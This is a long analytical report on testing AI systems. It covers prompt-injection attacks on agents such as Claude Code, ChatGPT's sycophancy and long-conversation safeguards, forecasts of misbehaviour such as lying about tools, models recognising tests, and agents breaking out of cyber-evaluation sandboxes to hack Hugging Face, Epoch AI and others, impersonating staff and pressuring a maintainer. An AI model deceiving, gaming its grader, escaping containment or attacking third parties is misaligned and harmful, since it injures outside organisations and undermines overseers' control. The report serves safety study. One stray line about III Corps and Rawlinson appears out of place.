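*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack AI agents with planted instructions. All 13 models failed at least once, with attack success rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A seventeenfold difference within one competition is useful to someone choosing between models. The lower rates are not good evidence of progress since 2025, because the attackers and tasks also changed.

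### Claude Code: none in 720, then ten in fifteen

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can run commands on the user's own computer. Users previously reviewed its actions one by one and approved 97 percent of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company slipped one dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, while a classifier stopped 89 percent of them. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans. Auto mode replaces most user approvals with the classifier and also scans the material the agent retrieves for hidden instructions.

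Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios beforehand. At least some of the attacks could succeed, since 5.83 percent of them worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in a comparable mode of its coding agent, Codex.

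But Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the newer models or to auto mode. The test could also show almost no benefit from auto mode, because the latest Claude models without it already had an average attack success rate of only 0.09 percent.

Another of Anthropic's tests was closer to being adaptive. Apollo Research, a British safety company, spent two weeks writing synthetic attacks meant to find the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier missed 12 percent of them, and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks covered more than prompt injection, and an action that gets past the classifier isn't necessarily a completed attack, but the result makes it hard to treat the zero as a general property of auto mode.

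Anthropic wrote in its post that auto mode does not eliminate risk. Cat Wu of Anthropic had been less careful at a conference before the results came out. Willison reported her as saying, "We've pretty much mitigated every attack."

By the rule of three, no successes in 720 independent trials give a 95 percent upper bound on the success rate of 3/720, or about 0.4 percent. But ten runs of the same scenario are likely to end the same way. If they always do, the test contains only 72 independent trials, and the bound is 3/72, or about 4 percent. More generally, if *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the effective number of trials is 720/(1 + 9*ρ*).

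| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Effective number of trials | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4% |

The attacker failed in every run, so the results cannot show which row is right. All three bounds apply only to the kinds of attack that the 72 scenarios represent, and other kinds could succeed more often.

On 26 August, less than two weeks after auto mode became the default in Claude Code, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a prompt injection attack that he had tested on Claude Opus 5 in that mode. The user only asks for a summary of a web page, and the agent ends up running the attacker's code, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Rehberger tested three variants five times each. They succeeded in three, three and four runs, or ten of fifteen, according to Crosley's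 *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt.

The two results are compatible, even though ten successes in fifteen runs would be practically impossible if this attack had a true success rate of 4 percent. Rehberger built his attack for this particular target and then counted how often it worked, so his count is weak evidence of how often attacks in general succeed. He called his results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. All 72 of Trajectory Labs' scenarios can fail every time while an attack designed for auto mode usually works, and a real attacker would choose the one that works.

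It is also doubtful that Rehberger's attack was a prompt injection. Willison (2026) first discussed it as one, then agreed with a commenter that Claude had never followed malicious instructions from the website. Instead, the attacker had set up the agent's environment so that reasonable steps by the agent led to harm. On that view, the attack fell outside what Trajectory Labs set out to test, and its result of zero still holds for the kind of injection it tested. But that result does not support the broader claim, which a user might care about, that Claude Code can safely open a hostile web page.

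Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called auto mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". This agrees with its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which recommended using the feature in isolated environments. On 22 October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. That decision is harder to reconcile with the recommendation, since many people never change a default or read the advice that goes with it. Anthropic's best argument is that auto mode replaces the decisions of users who approve nearly everything, so it may reduce harm even if a determined attacker can beat it.

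### The uses of a fixed list

A fixed list of attacks is cheap to run, and a developer can rerun it on every new version to check whether a change has weakened the defences. Outsiders can also use it to compare products, as Trajectory Labs did with Claude Code and Codex. A competition takes weeks and a lot of prize money (the one in 2025 offered $171,800), so holding one for every update is impractical.

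The organisers of the 2025 competition selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. Within ten attempts, most models broke nearly every rule tested. Failing this badly against old attacks is enough to show that a model is weak. A good score is less informative, because a developer can train a model on the attacks until it passes. To prevent this, the organisers plan to keep the set private and update it from new competitions.

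Attacks developed without a defence in place can work better against it than attacks adapted to it. Shi and colleagues compared the two kinds on Gemini 2.0 in 24 combinations of defence and attack method, and the unadapted attacks did better in eight. They suspect that some defences gave the automated attackers misleading feedback without making the model any safer, and they recommend testing with both kinds.

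### Defences that hold by design

Nasr and colleagues left one group of defences out of their tests because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the scenarios. In these "plan-then-execute" systems, such as CaMeL, the agent chooses its actions from the user's request before it reads anything untrusted. An email it opens later cannot add a step to the plan, however the attacker words it. The protection covers only the agent's choice of actions, so a hostile email could still put a false statement into a summary.

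This works only for tasks that the agent can plan in advance. It can plan "summarise my last email", but not "do what my last email asks", because the email determines the actions. Nasr and colleagues write that such defences suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. They also tested two filters, PIGuard and Protect AI. Each cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74 to 39 percent, and neither guaranteed protection.

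For coding agents, Rehberger and Willison both recommend a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords or access keys inside. An attacker who takes over the agent can then damage or steal only what is in the sandbox. This is less convenient for the user, because an agent without network access cannot look up documentation, and one without passwords cannot publish its code. The user then relies on the sandbox to contain the agent, rather than on a model to recognise every attack.

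## Harms that ChatGPT's tests missed, and forecasts checked after release

A chatbot can harm its users even when nobody is attacking it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI watched the update in use for two days and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

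### The tests the update passed

Before release, OpenAI tested the update on sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users who ask for something harmful. OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it.

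Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy as the problem.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the process. The company therefore weighed good test results against the unease of a few testers and released the update.

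The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. It relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the model's training as a reward. The test therefore partly measured the same immediate approval that training had rewarded. OpenAI believes that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

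OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call". It added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems with personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results are good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and said it would announce even small updates. It set no rule for how much concern among testers should stop a release. It also did not report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well, so outsiders cannot judge how strong a warning the company ignored.

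### Safeguards in long conversations

Four months later, in August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards for users in distress work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of ChatGPT's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT is trained to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to direct people to crisis lines, and classifiers block some answers that get past the training. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. The classifiers also sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

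A test of short exchanges misses this because a model's answer depends on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for weeks has given it a very different text to continue from the one a tester supplies with a single question. A long conversation also gives the model more chances to fail. Suppose it answers badly 0.1 percent of the time when a message calls for care. A person who sends 200 such messages has an 18 percent chance of getting at least one bad answer (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). If the rate rises to 1 percent after the hundredth message, the chance is 67 percent. A test made up of opening messages would report 0.1 percent in both cases. (The sum treats the answers as independent, which they are not, since one bad answer may make the next more likely.)

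In September, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower "reasoning" models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI said these models apply safety rules more consistently, but the change helps only if the system detects the distress.

### How common distress is, and how much the answers improved

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that around 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A similar share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. Based on the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had that spring, 0.15 percent would be 750,000 people and 0.07 percent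 would be 350,000.

The estimates are uncertain because the signs are so rare. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01 percent of messages, or 100 in a million. A detector that was right 99 percent of the time would find 99 of those 100 but also wrongly flag about 10,000 ordinary messages. A small change in the detector can therefore change the estimate a great deal, as OpenAI acknowledges.

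OpenAI reported the effect of an updated GPT-5 model in three ways. It automatically scored the model on more than 1,000 conversations in each subject, chosen because models tend to fail on them. Clinicians compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's. The company also estimated how much less often ChatGPT's answers in real use fell short of its guidelines.

| Subject | Answers meeting the guidelines in the automated test, previous GPT-5 → updated GPT-5 | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Fewer substandard answers in real use |
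|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% → 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 42% | about 80% |

The automated test can be compared with real traffic by converting its scores into percentage reductions in substandard answers. For psychosis and mania, these answers fell from 73 to 8 percent of the test, a drop of 89 percent, compared with a 65 percent drop in real use. For emotional reliance, the drop was 94 percent in the test and about 80 percent in real use. For suicide and self-harm, it was 61 percent in the test and 65 percent in real use, though the real-use figure also includes the effect of other new safeguards. The test correctly indicated improvement in all three subjects but overstated it in two.

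The reductions in real use are the more relevant evidence, but OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many bad answers remained. The reductions also depend on what counts as a bad answer, and clinicians rating the same response agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Whether an answer meets the guidelines is also only a proxy for whether the person came to less harm. OpenAI produced all of these figures itself, with clinicians from its own network.

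### The 2026 update and the lawsuits

OpenAI also reported in October that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published the following May, describes further training for dangers that become clear only gradually. It also describes "safety summaries", short temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In the company's test, safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 percent.

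A 50 percent improvement means that the earlier system responded safely in at most two thirds of the test conversations, since a higher starting rate would have risen past 100 percent. This is consistent with October's 95 percent figure because the new test used different conversations, which OpenAI had designed to be hard. The May post doesn't give the starting rates or any measurement from real use.

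Some people who say ChatGPT's safeguards failed have sued OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied this and attributed any harm to his misuse of the product. In October 2026, eight American states sued the company, alleging harm to young users and misleading claims about safety. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports dozens of private lawsuits and notes that the states' allegations "have not been established in court".

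One of the new private cases concerns events after the October 2025 improvements. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced troubling ideas about life and death over three months of conversation, and that it alerted nobody after their son asked about ending his life. He died in April 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI announced the safety summaries. If a court accepted the parents' account, it would show that the safeguards could still fail over a long period of use, but not how often they do. Bad answers could have become much rarer even if some terrible ones remained. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that GPT-4o, the model involved in many of the earlier claims, left the consumer app in February 2026.

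### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

The October figures measured what had already happened to users. OpenAI has since tried to predict, before release, how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
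2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list, and add any that turn up.
4. Have another model, the grader, check each response against a fixed description of every kind of misbehaviour. The share it marks is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

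The study used about 1.3 million conversations that ChatGPT users had with four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. These users had let OpenAI use their data, and the researchers removed identifying details. They excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing a tool's output.

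Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a traditional safety test of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The test covers nine of the eleven kinds of content. To turn a test score into a predicted rate of misbehavior, they fitted a line through the scores and real rates of earlier models. Each line used only three models, so this forecast was not a very strong baseline. The second forecast assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

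### How accurate the forecasts were

Only the forecast for GPT-5.4 was made without knowledge of the outcome. The other comparisons apply the method to releases whose results already existed. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were very good and others were badly wrong:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
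| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Presenting false information as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method. The simulation predicted almost exactly a threefold rise in lying about tools, which anyone assuming no change would have missed. The row on emotional reliance is more worrying, given what OpenAI had learned about users in distress. The forecast was for a slight fall, but the real rate rose two and a half times.

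The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common as predicted. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own period of use, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment, not the age of the conversations. That difference explained most of the largest errors. Without it, they calculate, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the software they used to generate responses differed from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this, but a new forecast is needed to check whether the fix worked.

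Across three releases, the researchers also tested how well each method predicted whether a kind of content would become more or less common. When the real rate changed by at least half, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. No model gave an unsafe answer to the prompts on that subject, although the rate in real use rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. When the change was smaller, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance.

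Focusing on large changes makes the simulation look better against a forecast of "no change", because that forecast is bound to do badly wherever much has changed. Nobody knows beforehand where the large changes will be. Across all 20 categories, the simulation did better than the "no change" forecast in 11 but was no more accurate overall.

The history of the GPT-5.4 forecast also matters. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions publicly on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the results. After looking, they corrected two mistakes, both of which had favoured their own method. The table gives the probability of a result at least this favourable if the simulation were really no better than its rival:

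| Version of the forecast | Against "no change" | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, results unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the forecast in the first row could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and it was not clearly more accurate than either alternative. The simulation probably predicts rates better than the traditional test does, but one release with 20 categories is limited evidence. Its practical advantage over assuming no change is that it can warn of a change.

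### Simulated tools and public conversations

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because what an agent does next depends on what its tools return. An unreleased model with access to real tools could do real damage during the test, so OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses. The simulating model could use the original session, a copy of the code from that time and records of earlier tool responses, and it had read-only access to network services.

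Williams and colleagues tested simulated tools on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A model saw one real and one simulated continuation of a session and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had no extra information, and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all the extra information. Random guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time. But GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and did the judging, so it may have missed flaws in its own simulations. Realistic sessions are also only a step towards accurate forecasts, which need to be checked against what happens after a release.

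People outside OpenAI cannot use its private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were off from the real rate by an average factor of 2.44, which is surprisingly good for such old conversations. The factor for OpenAI's recent data was 1.75. Tests with WildChat also found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the first model to show it, at close to the real rate.

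The errors for six kinds of misbehaviour involving agents and tools were about 37 times as large as for the others, a difference the average hides. WildChat has few conversations of this kind. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, so it is a poor source for studying safeguards that weaken over a long conversation.

### When a model recognises a test

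If a model can tell a test from real use, its good behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. Williams and colleagues looked for this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model to read a conversation and decide whether it came from a test. They checked how often the model's written reasoning mentioned, unprompted, that its alignment might be being tested. They also counted instances of "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the answer will be monitored or scored.

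| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test unprompted | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

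The model could recognize nearly every traditional test as a test, often from obvious features such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The simulation looked like real use because everything except the last response came from real use. When the model mistook real use for a test, the person was usually doing schoolwork or trying out the model's abilities.

A model may recognise a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted, and neither proves that it behaves differently. Recognition probably matters little on a mathematics problem, because knowing that it is being tested does not give a model the right answer. It matters much more in tests for deception or cheating, where a model that recognises the test can behave well for its duration. A monitoring model rated how much metagaming had affected GPT-5.2's decisions on a scale from 0 to 100. The average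 was about 50 in the tests for scheming and 73 in those for cheating, against 0.08 in real use. These ratings are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning. Giving a model the same task with and without the signs of a test would provide stronger evidence.

### Rare harms, new users and the developer's own grader

Simulation is least reliable for rare, catastrophic failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10 percent chance of containing one. For the GPT-5.4 release, Williams and colleagues set out to detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least about one in 35,000 responses. This threshold assumes that the automated search finds anything that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which the search found in a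 simulation run after the fact.

Old conversations are also a poor substitute for an adaptive attacker, who would write something no earlier user had sent. Random sampling would pick up few attacks of any kind, so a low forecast rate is weak evidence about deliberate misuse. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the traditional tests for rare and severe risks.

Ordinary users also behave differently when the model changes. The simulation replaces only one response, and everything before it comes from a conversation with the older model. If a new model is more flattering, people may confide in it more, write to it for longer and ask it different things. In early experiments, simulating several exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Still, emotional reliance might build up as users change their behaviour, and its forecast was too low by a factor of three. A simulation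 might have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update of 2025, since it probably showed in single responses, but only if somebody had thought to look for it or the automated search had detected it. Flattery is not among the 20 categories, although two of them cover some of its effects.

New abilities can make old conversations even less useful for testing. OpenAI reports that a model built to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. The problem was found during limited internal use, which exposed a small number of people to it first. Because access was limited and monitored, OpenAI could pause the model, write new tests based on what it had seen, strengthen the safeguards and then restore access.

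Finally, OpenAI built the model, the simulation and the grader. Using the same grader before and after release makes the rates comparable but hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all harmful answers both times, the forecast can look accurate even though the true rate is twice the measured one. The grader also uses the model's written reasoning to detect dishonesty, and would lose that evidence if future models revealed less of their reasoning.

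Sheahan and Carroll raise the same concern about their comparison of 15 models from four companies, which an OpenAI model judged. They call the possible bias "marking its own homework". A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. Published scores from Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, provide better support. They ranked the 11 models common to both studies almost identically. Outsiders have no such second source for the forecasts. They can repeat the simulation on WildChat with their own grader, but only OpenAI has the conversations needed to check whether the result was right.

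## The isolated test environments that AI agents left in 2026

OpenAI could simulate the tools in its Codex study, but tests of cyber capability usually need real ones, because the agent must have a working computer and real software to attack. Developers therefore run these tests in a sandbox to keep the agent away from other people's systems. In 2026, agents under evaluation at several AI companies and testing organisations reached such systems anyway and broke into some of them.

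### Why so much depends on isolation

A cyber evaluation is meant to measure the most a model can do, and Anthropic uses these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. If the model refused the task or a classifier blocked it, the score would be low however capable the model was, and the developer would not learn what a user with a good jailbreak could get from it. Developers therefore switch the classifiers off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that running without classifiers "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

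In this threat model, nobody has to intend harm. If an agent is told to obtain a hidden piece of text and cannot get it in the intended way, it may look for it on computers unrelated to the test.

Some sandboxes are meant to have no internet access. In other tests, the organisers allow it because a human attacker would have it. An agent that attacks a stranger's website has escaped only if its sandbox was meant to be closed. If the organisers let it go online, they were relying on the model's training to keep it to the task.

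### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Between 11 and 13 July, some of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's production servers, took passwords and access keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the company had released. Agents running Sol with reduced safeguards also took part.

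OpenAI had designed the sandboxes to keep each agent off the internet and apart from the other agents, although the agents shared some supporting services. The technical report explains which risks the controls were meant to address and says the controls reflected "OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". Its description of the controls mentions no test of whether a model as capable as those inside the sandboxes could get past them.

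*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and the three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of these 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

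Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues write that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the program would also check how they had obtained it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

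### Eight weeks of warnings

The agents had behaved in similar ways since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. The technical report gives the dates:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No action reported |
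| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A shared service had failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it with fixes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
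| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity in internal accounts | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended and twelve days after agents in the resumed tests had first reached the internet. The alert on 19 July was about damage to OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had not damaged those systems, Hugging Face might have made the link first, since it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

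On 27 June the monitoring tool worked, but the staff on call decided that the tests could go on, so better detection alone would not have been enough. The managers responsible for handling incidents did not learn in time how much the agents were communicating, much as III Corps's warning about the distant wire never reached Rawlinson.

The repairs of early July were the closest thing to a test of whether the isolation could contain the models inside it. On 6 July, after the rebuild, three attempts to reach the internet failed. About 35 hours later, an agent succeeded. OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about, but the agents found another. Even if the three attempts had been a planned test, their failure would have ruled out only success rates above about 63 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

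OpenAI also found afterwards that its training had sometimes rewarded models for probing their surroundings, and that this probing became more frequent during part of a training run for the model behind most of the attack. A sandbox that contained an earlier version of the model might therefore have failed to contain a later one.

### One testing firm and three developers

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest was in April. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

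Irregular, an outside security firm, supplied the test environments for these runs. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so Claude did not need to get past any barrier. Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

Trying the connection from inside the sandbox would have been far more effective than reading a sample of transcripts, because it doesn't depend on chance or require a capable model. With six such runs in 141,006, someone who read 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 65 percent chance of seeing none of them.

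The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real and continued. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had written in its reasoning that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that the environment was simulated. Mistaking the real world for a test in this way is the reverse of evaluation awareness. A newer research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases.

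In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that the company changed its diagnosis a month later and now identifies a security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm while pursuing a narrow task. The behaviour of Opus 4.7 supports the revision, because a false instruction about internet access can explain why an agent starts attacking a real company but not why it continues after recognising that the company is real.

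According to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had left a test environment at Irregular and hacked a company, and blamed a "misconfiguration" by Irregular. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* reports that a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May, partly by guessing passwords. Google, which learned of the intrusions from Irregular only in late July, says the model stopped in all three cases.

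Irregular described the Google case as "the same issue" that had already been reported. One firm's mistake exposed the models of three developers, so the cases are weak evidence about how often sandboxes fail in general. They also show that an outside tester does not give a developer an independent check on isolation if the tester also supplies the sandbox.

### The AI Security Institute's open tests

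The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge in late July, using seven models with their developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but writes that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

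Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five is high, but the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts an earlier agent had left behind. Mistakes in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible in some runs, although agents misbehaved in others where they had everything they needed.

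The first of these actions took place on 25 July. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data, and stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation.

No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox. The safeguard that failed was the models' training. AISI had trusted that training so much that it did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models, and writes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

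### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI's website

In October, three months after these incidents became public, agents in another test attacked a real website. Trajectory Labs, the firm that had tested Claude Code for Anthropic, wanted to see whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It told them to obtain the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly ordered them never to give up. Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI both published material about what followed, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*.

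TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that on 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's live website for administrators' passwords and confidential records. Epoch AI noticed and set up a decoy, along with a channel through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours, the agents sent the decoy 36,411 requests, more than three a second. They also sent 487 messages, some in the names of real employees. Trajectory Labs discovered this by reading transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs had not asked for permission beforehand.

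The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On 23 October, some agents got from the copy to the real site, and after Trajectory Labs blocked them, one got through again. A further restriction stopped direct connections, but an agent still retrieved some of the site's public pages. Each restriction first faced an adaptive attacker when the target was Epoch AI's live website. From 26 October, Epoch AI took part in more tests knowing that the agents had internet access, and received over 65,000 further requests.

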